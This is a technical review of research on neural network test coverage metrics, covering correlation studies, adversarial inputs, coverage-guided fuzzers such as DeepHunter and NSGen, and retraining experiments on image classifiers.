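Correlation studies must compare test sets of the same size. Adding inputs never lowers structural coverage and usually adds some failures, so comparing small and large test sets would show a correlation between coverage and the number of failures even for a useless metric. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* that early evidence for several metrics had a similar flaw, because the metrics' inventors had doubled a test set by adding adversarial images and then reported that coverage went up.

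Chen and colleagues found that ordinary images raised coverage slightly more than adversarial ones. ResNet-20 had 58.53% k-multisection coverage on 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.83%, while adding the other 5,000 ordinary test images raised it to 64.50%. A later version of the study, *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2020), found a wider gap on the digit classifier LeNet-5, where ordinary images added 7.24 percentage points and adversarial images added 4.34. The coverage gains in the early experiments may therefore have been unrelated to errors.

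### Adversarial inputs and ordinary errors

Chen and colleagues held test-set size fixed and measured seven metrics on nine networks. For each network and attack, they built 500 test sets of 1,000 inputs by mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. They also built 500 sets from ordinary inputs alone. The table gives the correlation between coverage and the share of failing inputs for four of the networks. The attack on the image classifiers is Carlini-Wagner, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the attack on the speech network is a similar one designed for audio.

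| Network and test sets | Neuron coverage | k-multisection | Strong activation | Surprise coverage (likelihood) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (digits), with attacks | −0.10 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| LeNet-5, ordinary only | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10), with attacks | −0.25 | −0.49 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-20, ordinary only | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| VGG-19 (ImageNet), with attacks | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
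| VGG-19, ordinary only | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.16 | −0.07 |
| DeepSpeech (spoken words), with attacks | −0.77 | −0.49 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| DeepSpeech, ordinary only | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

The structural metrics did badly even when the test inputs included adversarial attacks. K-multisection coverage correlated negatively with the share of adversarial inputs in 45% of the combinations of network and attack, and its correlation reached 0.4, the level Chen and colleagues call moderate, in only 3%. Strong activation coverage, the best of the structural metrics, reached that level in 17%.

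Some of that lead reflects the choice of attack. On ResNet-20, strong activation coverage had a correlation of 0.73 with failures when FGSM generated the adversarial images, and 0.14 when Carlini-Wagner did. FGSM does not minimize its changes to the image, so it more easily pushes neuron activations past the range seen in training. The metric therefore probably reflected the size of the change more than the error.

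Without adversarial inputs, no metric's correlation with failures reached 0.4 on any network, and 74% of the correlations were not statistically significant. On LeNet-5, the correlation for surprise coverage fell from 0.91 with adversarial inputs to 0.12 without them.

That drop is only weak evidence that coverage cannot detect natural errors at all, because the ordinary test sets differ so little in how many inputs fail. The share of failing inputs ranges from almost none to almost all in the mixed sets but barely varies in the ordinary ones. LeNet-5 misclassifies 1.32% of its test images, so a random set of 1,000 contains about 13 errors, give or take 4. VGG-19 misclassifies 35%, but random sets of 1,000 still mostly fall within 15 errors of the average. Such similar test sets leave very little difference for a metric to detect, and Chen and colleagues offer much the same explanation. The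 results on ordinary sets are still a good reason not to assume that results from attacks carry over to natural errors.

A fairer test deliberately varies the number of errors. According to Guo and colleagues, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) did this in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* by keeping test sets the same size and changing how many failing inputs they contained. Li, Ma and colleagues found no significant correlation between neuron-based coverage and the misclassification rate on natural inputs.

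Li and colleagues also offer an explanation for the earlier positive results. Metrics such as k-multisection coverage divide a network's behaviour into a huge number of small regions. Adversarial examples occur throughout that space, while the available natural images are very sparse in it. A tool that searches for errors will therefore find them in whichever regions it explores, and if it also happens to visit many regions, its developers may credit coverage for the errors. The same observation weakens the case for visiting new regions, because a tester who wants adversarial failures can find plenty in regions already visited.

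### Robustness across a hundred networks

*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, by Dong and colleagues (2019), compares 100 networks, rather than test sets, using 25 metrics of coverage, robustness, and attack and defence. One of the robustness metrics, CLEVER, estimates how far an input must move before the network's prediction changes, so a higher score means a more robust network.

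The Kendall correlation between neuron coverage and the CLEVER robustness score was between −0.16 and −0.29. Kendall correlation is the share of network pairs that two metrics rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, −0.29 means that the network with higher coverage was less robust in about 65% of pairs. Using neuron coverage to pick the more robust of two networks would have been slightly worse than picking at random.

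Coverage depends heavily on architecture, which weakens comparisons between networks. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, ran standard test sets through ten networks. With a threshold of 0.75, the CIFAR-10 test images gave 75% neuron coverage on a 21-layer ResNet and 46% on a 16-layer VGG. Depth had no consistent effect. Coverage rose from 24% to 67% as LeNet went from five layers to seven, but fell from 48% to 42% as VGG went from 11 to 19.

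A correlation across networks of different designs may partly reflect how many neurons each design keeps active. The result from Dong and colleagues is good evidence that high coverage does not guarantee robustness, but much weaker evidence about whether, for a given network, a test set with higher coverage is better.

Guo and colleagues describe two 2024 studies that compared coverage with other measures of model quality. Zheng and colleagues found no strong positive correlation between coverage and fairness, and Shi, Yin and Zheng found a negative correlation between coverage and the rewards earned by reinforcement learning agents.

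### Raising coverage inside an attack

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, went beyond measuring the coverage of existing test sets and deliberately pushed it up. They took two gradient-based attacks, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, and added a term that rewards spreading activity across the neurons of a layer. For Carlini-Wagner, the attack looks for the change δ to an image x that minimises

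c × L(x + δ) + ‖δ‖ + w × Σₗ D(aₗ(x + δ), U)

The first term is low when the network gives a wrong answer, and the second keeps the change small. In the third, aₗ is the pattern of activations in layer l, U is a perfectly even pattern, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The weight w controls how strongly the attack evens out the activations.

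Suppose a layer has four neurons that account for 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% of its total activation. The divergence from an even split is about 1.22, and it would be 0 if each neuron accounted for 25%. Lowering this divergence term makes the less active neurons more active, so more of them should pass a coverage threshold.

Evening out the activations in a layer mostly raised coverage. At a threshold of 0.2, coverage rose by an average of 17% over its starting value, and by as much as 99% on one digit classifier. But evening out a layer also lowers the activations of its most active neurons, so average coverage at a threshold of 0.75 fell by 16% on one of the driving networks.

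Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 test suites, each from 100 images split equally among the classes. They used eight networks: four digit classifiers, two CIFAR-10 classifiers and two networks that choose a steering angle. They varied the weight w, the layers it applied to and the strength of the attacks, then correlated neuron coverage with three outcomes.

The study defined fault detection as the attack's success rate, the share of altered images that the network got wrong. Steering angles have no classes, so the study divided them into 25 intervals of 2 degrees and counted a prediction in the wrong interval as an error. This oracle is crude because a change of a fraction of a degree can move a prediction from one interval to the next.

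For naturalness they used two automatic scores, the Inception Score and FID, and left out the digits because both scores depend on the structure of photographs. For output balance they used Pielou's evenness, a measure from ecology. If p(c) is the share of a suite's images that the network assigns to class c, and C is the number of classes, then

evenness = −Σ p(c) × log p(c) / log C

A suite scores 1 if its predictions are spread equally over ten classes, and about 0.30 if they are split equally between two of them.

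| Outcome | Strong positive correlations with coverage | Negative correlations of any strength |
|---|---|---|
| Fault detection | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Output balance | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The 64 fault-detection results come from eight networks, two attacks and four coverage thresholds. The two columns use different standards, which exaggerates the contrast between them. A correlation had to reach 0.7 to count as strongly positive, while any value below zero counted as negative. Only one of the 33 negative results was as strong as −0.7. Most of the 64 results were weak, whether positive or negative, and the averages for PGD ranged from −0.08 to 0.10, depending on the threshold.

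That one strong negative result, −0.83 for the CIFAR-10 classifier DenseNet121, is not very informative, because coverage barely changed and so is unlikely to have harmed the tests. At the threshold used, 0, the original images already covered 96.46% of the neurons, and the new term never raised that figure by more than a relative 0.06%.

The correlations' inconsistency across networks is a bigger problem for neuron coverage than the negative values are. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack with a threshold of 0.2, the correlation was 0.76 on a ten-layer digit classifier and −0.23 on a similar five-layer one. Even if coverage is a useful guide for some networks, testers cannot know in advance which ones.

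The attack's success rate also fell steadily as w rose, from an average of 65% with the coverage term off to 53% with w = 1 and 35% with w = 100,000. DeepXplore also found fewer failing inputs with its coverage term on. But a search with two goals will usually do worse on the first than a search with only that goal. A term that rewarded something irrelevant, such as green corners in the image, might also have lowered the success rate. Without such a control, the decline shows the effect of adding a second goal but not whether coverage is an especially bad one.

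The naturalness result is harder to dismiss, because increasing coverage usually made the images less natural even though the two attacks already limit or penalise changes to the pixels. Outputs also became less balanced across classes. Some classes activate more neurons than others, so an attack that increases coverage tends to produce images that the network assigns to those classes. A tester who wants failures from every class would have to specify that separately.

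Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that they show a lack of correlation, not causation, and do not claim neuron coverage is useless. They warn against using it as the objective for generating tests. They are less careful in their abstract, where they make the causal claim that higher coverage "leads to fewer defects detected".

### Studies that find a signal

The most consistent positive result is for surprise coverage. In the earlier version of their study, Chen and colleagues found that its likelihood form correlated at least moderately with the share of adversarial inputs on five of nine networks. In the later version, Yan and colleagues used ten networks, including a text classifier, and again found that surprise coverage rises with the share of failing inputs while the structural metrics do not, as long as the test sets contain every class.

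However, the correlation depends on the maximum score, and there is no known way to choose it. Chen and colleagues first set it to the highest score of any test input, then lowered it so that the most surprising 10% of inputs fell outside the range. With FGSM images, the correlation dropped from 0.91 to 0.08 on LeNet-5 and from 0.71 to −0.86 on ResNet-20. This is probably because many adversarial images now lay beyond the last bucket, so a test set with more of them had fewer inputs to fill the buckets within the range. This is a serious problem in practice because a maximum low enough to exclude static may also remove the correlation.

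Surprise coverage also did badly on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the distance form had correlations of about −0.7 with the share of adversarial inputs, and on ImageNet the correlations for both forms were close to zero. Chen and colleagues point out that the score compares an input with training examples of its predicted class, and on these datasets the prediction is often wrong.

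Structural coverage seems to measure how many classes a test set contains. Yan and colleagues built test sets of equal size with different numbers of classes and found that neuron, top-k and k-multisection coverage rise with the number of classes. Guo and colleagues report that this relationship is clearest when there are few classes, and that surprise coverage and boundary coverage show little of it.

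Yan and colleagues then limited each test set to 10% of the classes, and the same structural metrics did correlate with the share of failing inputs. A plausible explanation is that different classes activate different neurons, so a set containing all ten digits already activates most of them. In a set of only 4s, an image that the network mistakes for a 9 probably adds coverage by activating neurons that the other 4s do not. Yan and colleagues suggest giving a coverage-guided fuzzer seeds from only a few classes at a time. The idea is sensible, but their study did not run a fuzzer that way.

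In *Can Coverage Criteria Guide Failure Discovery for Image Classifiers?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied 11 metrics on natural images rather than adversarial inputs, using six datasets and nine networks. The best metrics for diversity were those that measure neurons together. Coverage of critical decision paths correlated highly with diversity, while metrics that measure each neuron separately did worse. This fits the clown example, in which only the combination of neuron values was new.

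Surprise, boundary coverage and strong activation coverage, which all compare an input with the training data, were the useful metrics for finding natural errors. Wang and colleagues used them to rank images so that a person with limited time could label the most likely errors first. Guo and colleagues report that distance-based surprise coverage was better at ranking errors early than the metrics based on neuron outputs and measures of the network's uncertainty.

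This is compatible with the near-zero correlations that Chen and colleagues found on ordinary images, because the two designs test different things. Ordering images tests whether an individual error tends to score higher than an individual correct answer. Random sets of 1,000 images average that difference away, since each contains nearly the same share of errors. Wang and colleagues' result is therefore the better evidence about natural errors, and it favours surprise.

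Simpler measures may do as well or better. Guo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Weiss and Tonella (2022) in which DeepGini, a measure of how evenly a classifier spreads its confidence over the classes, ordered tests better overall than coverage did. DeepGini needs only the network's output, so it is much easier to compute than surprise. The conflicting results leave it unclear whether DeepGini or surprise is better at finding errors, but a tester could reasonably start with DeepGini.

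Mutation testing is another alternative to coverage. Jahangirova and Tonella (2020) compared coverage with mutation scores on test suites with different error rates. According to Guo and colleagues' summary, the mutation scores responded more to errors than neuron coverage or surprise adequacy did. That makes some sense, since a mutation score counts changes in the network's answers, while coverage counts changes in internal activity that may not affect those answers. The disadvantage of mutation testing is that it requires making and running many altered models.

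### Counting violations instead of errors

All of these studies need correct labels to count failures. Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics*, studied the common case in which testers have no such labels. They used the violation rate, which is the share of tests that break a metamorphic relation. For example, if a slight rotation should not change a network's answer but does so on 30 of 200 images, the violation rate for that relation is 15%.

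Some neuron coverage metrics correlated with the violation rate, but Guo and colleagues report that the correlations were not stable when the dataset, test set size or metamorphic relation changed. A tester who confirmed a correlation on rotated digits would have to check it again before relying on it for blurred photographs.

The violation rate also excludes mistakes that a network makes both before and after the change, so a metric could track violations well and still miss these mistakes.

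### Correlation and guidance

A fuzzer uses coverage to choose which passing mutant to alter next, and a metric could be useful for this choice even if it cannot rank finished test sets. In the 0xdeadbeef example, an input that matches the first three bytes raises coverage without causing a failure. In a correlation study, this input would be evidence against coverage, but it brings a fuzzer close to the bug.

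A metric can also rank test sets well but be a poor guide for a search. Surprise coverage had a correlation of 0.91 with failures on LeNet-5, but the adversarial images in those test sets came from attacks that were not designed to raise it. When Kang and colleagues searched for surprising pixels directly, they got static. A correlation found among one kind of input may disappear when a search produces another kind to raise the score.

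Guo and colleagues conclude that researchers have not explored the effect of coverage guidance well enough. Measuring that effect requires running the same generator with and without it. Shenao Yan and colleagues (2020) and Yang and colleagues ran a related experiment comparing DeepHunter with gradient-based attacks.

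## Experiments that compare guidance methods

A fair test of coverage guidance runs one fuzzer several times with the same seeds, transformations and running time, and changes only the feedback that decides which mutants to keep. It needs at least three versions of the fuzzer:

- a coverage version, which keeps passing mutants that raise coverage;
- a random version, which keeps the same share of passing mutants but picks them by chance;
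- a version that keeps nothing and alters only the original seeds.

The version that keeps mutants at random separates the effect of coverage from the effect of repeated mutation. Suppose the version that keeps mutants based on coverage finds 2,000 failing inputs and the version that keeps none finds 400. If the random version also finds 2,000, coverage guidance has not increased the number of failures found. Another version that keeps the mutants with the highest loss would show whether coverage works better than a signal that takes very little computation.

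Running time has to be equal because computing coverage takes time that an unguided fuzzer could spend on more mutants.

### How rarely researchers run this test

Guo and colleagues searched for work on coverage-guided testing from October 2017 to April 2025 and found 89 papers. They counted what the studies of test generators measured:

| Measurement | Studies |
|---|---|
| Number or share of failing inputs | 36 |
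| Coverage reached by the new inputs | 29 |
| Validity, checked by people | 18 |
| Validity, checked automatically | 18 |
| Variety of the errors | 9 |
| Effect of coverage guidance | 8 |
| Number of seeds that led to a failure | 3 |

Even the count of eight is generous, because one of the studies, which introduced a tool called RNN-Test for networks that process sequences, compared two coverage metrics, according to Guo and colleagues. In two of the others, coverage lowered the number of failing inputs (the DeepXplore paper) and appeared to raise it (the DeepHunter paper).

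The usual outcome measure is also weak. According to Guo and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues found in 2024 that generators tend to produce redundant failing inputs from a limited range of transformations.

Most of the evidence comes from small images. MNIST appears in 64 studies, CIFAR-10 in 48 and ImageNet in 25, and 50 studies use a version of LeNet. Computing coverage takes little computation on networks as small as LeNet, so these studies provide little evidence about whether guidance is worth the computation it requires on a large network.

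### DeepHunter against gradient-based attacks

Shenao Yan and colleagues found in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020) that the gradient-based attack PGD was better than DeepHunter at causing misclassifications. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN) and added EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs in ten classes. They also added the larger network ResNet-56 and the one-step attack FGSM.

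The networks misclassified a larger share of the images generated by gradient-based methods than of those generated by DeepHunter (p < 0.001).

PGD's advantage over DeepHunter is good evidence that a tester who only wants misclassifications should use the gradient. It is much weaker evidence about coverage, because PGD follows the gradient of the loss while DeepHunter alters images at random. A random fuzzer without coverage would probably do worse than PGD too.

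Rotation and blur do not seem to cause DeepHunter's deficit. Yang and colleagues ran two restricted versions of the tool, one with those transformations and one without, and the misclassification rates did not differ significantly (p = 0.45). A real difference could still exist, but there is no sign of one large enough to explain the deficit.

### Retraining on failures that raise coverage

Shenao Yan and colleagues also asked whether coverage identifies useful training data. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the procedure was:

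1. Split the training images into several groups.
2. Alter the images in one group at random.
3. Keep the altered images that the network misclassifies and that raise coverage, and add them to the training set.
4. Repeat with the next group, so that each training set contains the one before it and has at least as much coverage.
5. Retrain the original network separately on each training set and measure its robustness.

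Robustness went up and down along the series, whereas it should have risen if coverage measured the quality of the data. Yang and colleagues saw the same in their replication.

They then ran a more direct test, building two series of training sets from misclassified images, one using only images that raised coverage and the other using only images that did not. At each step, they retrained the latest version of the network and measured coverage on that version, as a developer fixing a product would. They compared the results on eleven measures, including the share of attack images that the network got wrong, its confidence in wrong answers, and how far an attack had to change an image. None of the differences was significant, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487.

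This comparison is unusually well controlled, because every image in both series is a failure produced by the same transformations. But each series yields only a handful of retrained networks, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect, and Yang and colleagues report p-values but not the size of the differences. The experiment also uses coverage only to sort failures the tool has already found, so coverage might still help guide the search for them.

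Networks retrained on gradient-based attacks were less accurate on DeepHunter's tests than the original networks (p = 0.024), and retraining on DeepHunter's images didn't fix the failures that the attacks had found. Both kinds of retraining also lowered accuracy on ordinary images (p = 0.002).

Shenao Yan and colleagues suggested, plausibly, that this happens because the attacks cannot rotate or blur an image and so cannot teach a network to cope with those changes. If so, retraining on attacks should at least help against changes in brightness, contrast and noise. Yang and colleagues tested this with their two restricted versions of DeepHunter and found that retraining helped no more against these changes than against rotation and blur.

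A tester therefore has a reason to run both kinds of tool, though that reason may have nothing to do with coverage. A fuzzer that applied DeepHunter's transformations without any feedback might expose the same weaknesses.

### Seven coverage metrics in one fuzzer

Vekariya and colleagues came closer to varying only the feedback. They ran their modified DeepHunter with seven coverage metrics, three seed-selection rules and four datasets (MNIST, SVHN, GTSRB and CIFAR-100), for a total of 84 combinations. The metrics were neuron, k-multisection and boundary coverage, the three forms of surprise coverage, and latent dispersion, which measures how spread out each class is in the network's internal representation. Each run lasted 15,000 iterations and started from all the test images that the network classified correctly.

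They then measured the coverage of the failing inputs from each run. The table gives part of the result for CIFAR-100, in percent:

| Metric that guided the fuzzer | Neuron coverage | k-multisection coverage | Boundary coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 63.10 | 74.92 | 15.76 |
| k-multisection | 63.68 | 75.83 | 17.08 |
| Boundary | 65.25 | 78.12 | 21.47 |
| Surprise, likelihood form | 65.60 | 78.85 | 22.71 |
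| Surprise, distance form | 65.90 | 79.39 | 23.64 |
| Surprise, Mahalanobis form | 62.36 | 75.35 | 16.54 |
| Latent dispersion | 66.21 | 79.83 | 24.43 |
| Original test images, no fuzzing | 44.89 | 61.94 | 2.01 |

Vekariya and colleagues conclude that the choice of guidance metric makes little difference to coverage. Their results roughly support this for neuron and k-multisection coverage, where the best and worst guides are within five percentage points of each other, but less so for surprise coverage. On MNIST, likelihood-based surprise coverage ranged from 20.1% to 41.0% depending on the guide, and the original test images already scored 40.6%.

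More surprisingly, none of the three structural metrics was highest when it guided the fuzzer. Guiding the fuzzer by neuron coverage gave the second-lowest neuron coverage in the table, and guiding it by k-multisection coverage gave four points less k-multisection coverage than guiding it by dispersion. The same was true on the other three datasets. If the feedback strongly influenced the search, each metric should be highest when the fuzzer uses it as guidance.

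The order of the rows is also suspicious. Without the Mahalanobis form, every structural score rises from the top of the table to the bottom. The order is the same on SVHN and GTSRB, and for strong activation coverage, which the table omits. Seven metrics with such different definitions are unlikely to produce the same ranking on all three datasets if each steers the search differently. Something else about the runs, such as the number of failing inputs used in each measurement, may explain the small differences that remain.

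All 84 combinations use coverage guidance, so the experiment can compare metrics with each other but cannot show that guidance helps. We would see near-equal results if all seven metrics were equally good guides, but also if the fuzzer would have done just as well without them. The large rise over the original test images doesn't show that guidance helps either, because images altered by fog, blur and rain would probably push neurons outside their usual range even without guidance.

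### Seed selection had a larger effect

The rule for choosing the next seed mattered much more than the metric. Vekariya and colleagues measured seed queue utilization, the share of original seeds that led to at least one failure. This is a better measure than the number of failing inputs because a fuzzer can't raise it by repeatedly altering one weak image.

They compared TensorFuzz's and DeepHunter's rules for choosing seeds with their own, Equalized Sampling, which counts how often the fuzzer has altered descendants of each original seed and skips a seed once its count passes 100. Averaged over the four datasets, 77.6% of seeds led to a failure under Equalized Sampling, compared with 65% under DeepHunter's rule and 7% under TensorFuzz's. This version of TensorFuzz's rule picks from the five newest entries in the queue and one entry drawn from the whole queue, so only about one pick in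 six can reach an older seed.

Equalized Sampling did best on CIFAR-100, where 99.4% of seeds led to a failure. It is unclear whether the limit of 100 caused this result. With 7,400 seeds, 15,000 iterations allow about two picks per seed on average, so few seeds can have come near the limit. Varying the limit between 50 and 250 changed utilization by only about one percentage point. The fuzzer also takes seeds in queue order under this rule, which may explain most of the result.

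On SVHN, Equalized Sampling (48.8%) and DeepHunter's rule (48.1%) almost tied. Vekariya and colleagues suggest this is because many SVHN seeds never trigger new coverage. The run may also have been too short to separate the two rules. There were 24,166 seeds, so if each iteration picks one, 15,000 iterations can reach at most 62% of them under any rule.

### The retraining results

For each metric, Vekariya and colleagues retrained the network on the failing inputs from that metric's run and tested it on failing inputs from the other metrics' runs. Accuracy rose steeply on all four datasets:

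| Dataset | Failing inputs | Accuracy on them before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 163,327 | 2.66% | 89.44% |
| SVHN | 261,509 | 7.12% | 68.63% |
| GTSRB | 190,984 | 1.13% | 77.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 923,289 | 0.39% | 85.44% |

The average gain was 77.5 percentage points, and the choice of metric again made little difference. Accuracy on the original test images fell by 0.37 points on average. It fell by about two to three points on GTSRB and rose by more than three on CIFAR-100.

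These gains are less impressive than they look. The starting accuracy is close to zero because the test consists of inputs that the network got wrong. The networks also trained on the same kinds of fog, blur and contrast changes that appear in the test. The standard technique of adding random fog and blur to ordinary training images might have achieved much the same gains, but the study does not compare against it.

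The check on ordinary accuracy has a more serious problem. The seeds were test images, so the retraining data consisted of altered test images with their correct labels. On CIFAR-100, where almost every seed led to a failure under Equalized Sampling, the network could train on altered copies of nearly all the test images it had previously classified correctly. It was then tested on the original test set to check that it had not forgotten anything. A network can learn a photograph's label from a foggy copy of it, so this test set is not independent of the retraining data. Vekariya and colleagues treat it as independent because the retraining data did not include the unaltered images.

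This overlap may also explain the largest effect of seed selection. Retraining on CIFAR-100 cut accuracy on the original images by 42.8 points with TensorFuzz's rule but raised it by 3.4 points with Equalized Sampling. Vekariya and colleagues attribute the loss to overfitting on mutants of a few seeds, which is reasonable. But only about a tenth of the seeds had led to a failure under TensorFuzz's rule, so the network was also retrained on altered copies of far fewer test images than with Equalized Sampling. Retraining on mutants of one half of the test set and measuring accuracy on the other half would distinguish the two explanations.

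The rule also affected how much retraining improved accuracy on fuzzed images. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose by 84.1 points with Equalized Sampling, 77.4 with DeepHunter's rule and 24.0 with TensorFuzz's. The same doubt applies to these gains, because the retraining and test images came from different runs but could share seeds.

### What guidance costs

Running time varied widely between metrics. In experiments by Vekariya and colleagues with a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-100, 15,000 iterations took 126 minutes when guided by latent dispersion, 2,406 minutes with neuron coverage, and 9,354 minutes (six and a half days) with k-multisection coverage.

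A tester with a fixed amount of computer time cares about

failures per hour = iterations per hour × failures per iteration

Dispersion guidance completed about 7,143 iterations an hour and k-multisection guidance about 96. k-multisection guidance therefore has to find about 74 times as many failures per iteration to find the same number per hour.

That is usually impossible, because no more than 100% of mutants can fail. If each iteration tries the same number of mutants and more than 1/74 of them (1.35%) fail under dispersion guidance, k-multisection guidance finds fewer failures even if all its mutants fail. The real failure rate was probably well above 1.35%, since the 923,289 failing inputs for CIFAR-100 come to nearly three per iteration, even if they are the total for all 21 runs on that dataset.

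An unguided fuzzer would skip the coverage calculation and should take no longer than the dispersion run, so the argument against k-multisection coverage is at least as strong when the alternative is no guidance. Neuron coverage takes about 19 times as long as dispersion, so it could not find as many failures in the same time if more than about 5% of the inputs from the dispersion run fail.

The gap is much smaller on a small network. With LeNet-5 on MNIST, neuron coverage took 184 minutes and dispersion took 112, a ratio of 1.6. Most studies use networks of about this size, so the time that guidance adds has been easy to overlook.

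The times also depend on how researchers set up each metric. Vekariya and colleagues divided each neuron's range into 1,500 sections for k-multisection coverage, and fewer sections would take less computation. They computed dispersion and surprise from the final layer only, but tracked neurons throughout the network for the structural metrics. In their runs, the likelihood and Mahalanobis forms of surprise coverage were almost as fast as dispersion, averaging 148 and 152 minutes over the four datasets, compared with 128 for dispersion. However, Huang, Sun and colleagues, in *Neuron Semantic-Guided Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks Fuzzing* (2024), found the likelihood form too slow on large datasets and didn't have enough graphics memory to use the Mahalanobis form on CIFAR-100.

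K-multisection guidance showed no advantage in coverage or in retraining to suggest that it finds more varied or more realistic failures. Finding such failures could make a slow metric worthwhile when a person has to inspect each failing image, because computer time may then not be the limit.

### NSGen: describing neurons in words

The most favourable recent result for guidance comes from NSGen, the tool that Huang and colleagues introduced. It keeps a mutant when the network seems to reach its answer for different reasons than it did on the seed. The steps are:

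1. For each neuron, collect the 15 images that activate it most, and have a captioning model describe what they have in common, such as "beak" or "black-and-white stripes".
2. For the seed and the mutant, find the neuron in each of several layers that contributed most to the network's answer.
3. Write a sentence for each image that names the predicted class and lists the descriptions of those neurons, in the form "a photo of a bulbul with stick, eye, beak".
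4. Turn both sentences into vectors with CLIP and compute their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way.
5. Keep the mutant if the similarity is below a threshold, which was 0.71 for CIFAR-100.

Huang and colleagues' comparison of NSGen with twelve coverage metrics is close to the ideal design. All the methods started from 1,000 random test images, used the same 95 mutations and stopped after 10,000 iterations or six hours. The researchers ran everything five times with new seeds and averaged the results. They tested three networks on each of four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a collection of flower photographs in 102 classes.

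NSGen found 21.4% to 61.2% more failing inputs than NLC, a metric based on how neurons vary together, which Huang and colleagues regard as the state of the art. But TensorFuzz's metric was the best coverage metric in nine of the twelve cases. NSGen found about 4% to 60% more failing inputs than the best coverage metric in each case. The smallest lead was for ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, where NSGen found 9,653 failing inputs and TensorFuzz's metric found 9,320. Both figures are close to the limit of 10,000, which left little room for a larger gap.

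Huang and colleagues followed the set-up of the NLC paper but left out its random fuzzing baseline, which used no guidance. In their experiment, NLC found between 5,010 and 5,418 failing inputs on CIFAR-10 and between 6,369 and 7,302 on ImageNet. These counts are far lower than NLC's in the original experiment and close to what random fuzzing achieved there (4,730 and 6,448). Differences in the networks or the mutations may be responsible. Until someone runs a method and random fuzzing in the same experiment, the method's lead over NLC doesn't show that it is better than no guidance.

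NSGen's feedback also reflects the changed predictions that it is meant to find, because the sentence in step 3 names the class that the network predicts. When a mutation changes the prediction, the word in the sentence changes too, which lowers the similarity and makes NSGen more likely to keep the mutant. In an example from the paper, blurring a photograph of a bulbul, a songbird, makes the network predict "indri", a kind of lemur.

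Two experiments in which Huang and colleagues removed parts of NSGen support this reading. In one, they dropped the sentences and compared only which neurons had contributed most. The number of failing inputs fell to about the level of NLC:

| Network and dataset | NSGen | NSGen without sentences | NLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 9,815 | 6,925 | 6,651 |
| MobileNet, flowers | 8,695 | 5,920 | 6,031 |
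| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 8,393 | 4,923 | 5,344 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 9,653 | 7,345 | 7,505 |

In the other, they kept the sentences but listed every neuron in the chosen layers. That list should be the same for every image, so only the predicted class in each sentence can change. The tool then kept few mutants, but nearly all were failures (948 of 955 on ImageNet and 1,000 of 1,008 on CIFAR-100).

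Using the network's prediction as feedback is a sensible way to look for failures, and it takes almost no extra computation. The natural baseline for NSGen is therefore a fuzzer that keeps a mutant whenever the predicted class changes, with no captions or neuron analysis. If this fuzzer found failures as well as NSGen does, the neuron descriptions would still help people understand failures but would not contribute to finding them.

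NSGen finds more failures than NLC in a fixed number of iterations, but NLC might find more in a fixed number of hours. On ResNet50, NSGen took 1.3 seconds on average to produce each failing input, while NLC took less than a second on every dataset. When Huang and colleagues had each method produce 1,000 inputs, NSGen found the most failures on three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the distance form of surprise coverage found more, with 957 failures to NSGen's 800 on ResNet50. That metric is very selective, keeping only 888 mutants in the main experiment on the same network and dataset, of which 877 failed.

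Huang and colleagues also retrained each network with 1,000 of NSGen's failing inputs added to the training data. They made those inputs from one half of the test set and measured accuracy on the other half, which avoids the overlap in the previous study. Accuracy against PGD rose by 8.6 percentage points on average. Almost all of that gain came from the flower dataset, where the three networks improved by 16 to 44 points. No network gained more than about half a point on any other dataset. The flower dataset has only 1,020 training images, so the extra inputs nearly doubled it. The study compared the retrained networks with the original ones, so it doesn't show whether failing inputs from another method would have helped just as much.

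### Tools that change several things at once

*AdapFuzzer* (Dan, Admodisastro and colleagues, 2026) reports that its tool achieved higher neuron coverage and produced more failing inputs than state-of-the-art fuzzers. The tool differs from an ordinary coverage-guided fuzzer in three ways.

To choose varied seeds, the method draws a few candidates at random at each step, measures how far each is from the nearest seed already in the queue, and adds the one with the greatest distance. The distances come from a separate network trained to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart.

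It also replaces fixed transformations with a generative adversarial network, whose generator learns to make small input changes that cause errors in the network under test. A control module uses the results so far, including coverage and failures, to adjust which seeds are chosen and how they are mutated.

AdapFuzzer combines all of these changes, so comparing it with earlier fuzzers cannot isolate the effect of coverage. The generator alone might account for the extra failures, since it trains directly on whether its changes fool the network. In that respect, AdapFuzzer is closer to a gradient-based attack than to DeepHunter, and gradient-based attacks find more failures than DeepHunter. The varied seeds could also contribute, given how much seed selection mattered in Vekariya and colleagues' results.

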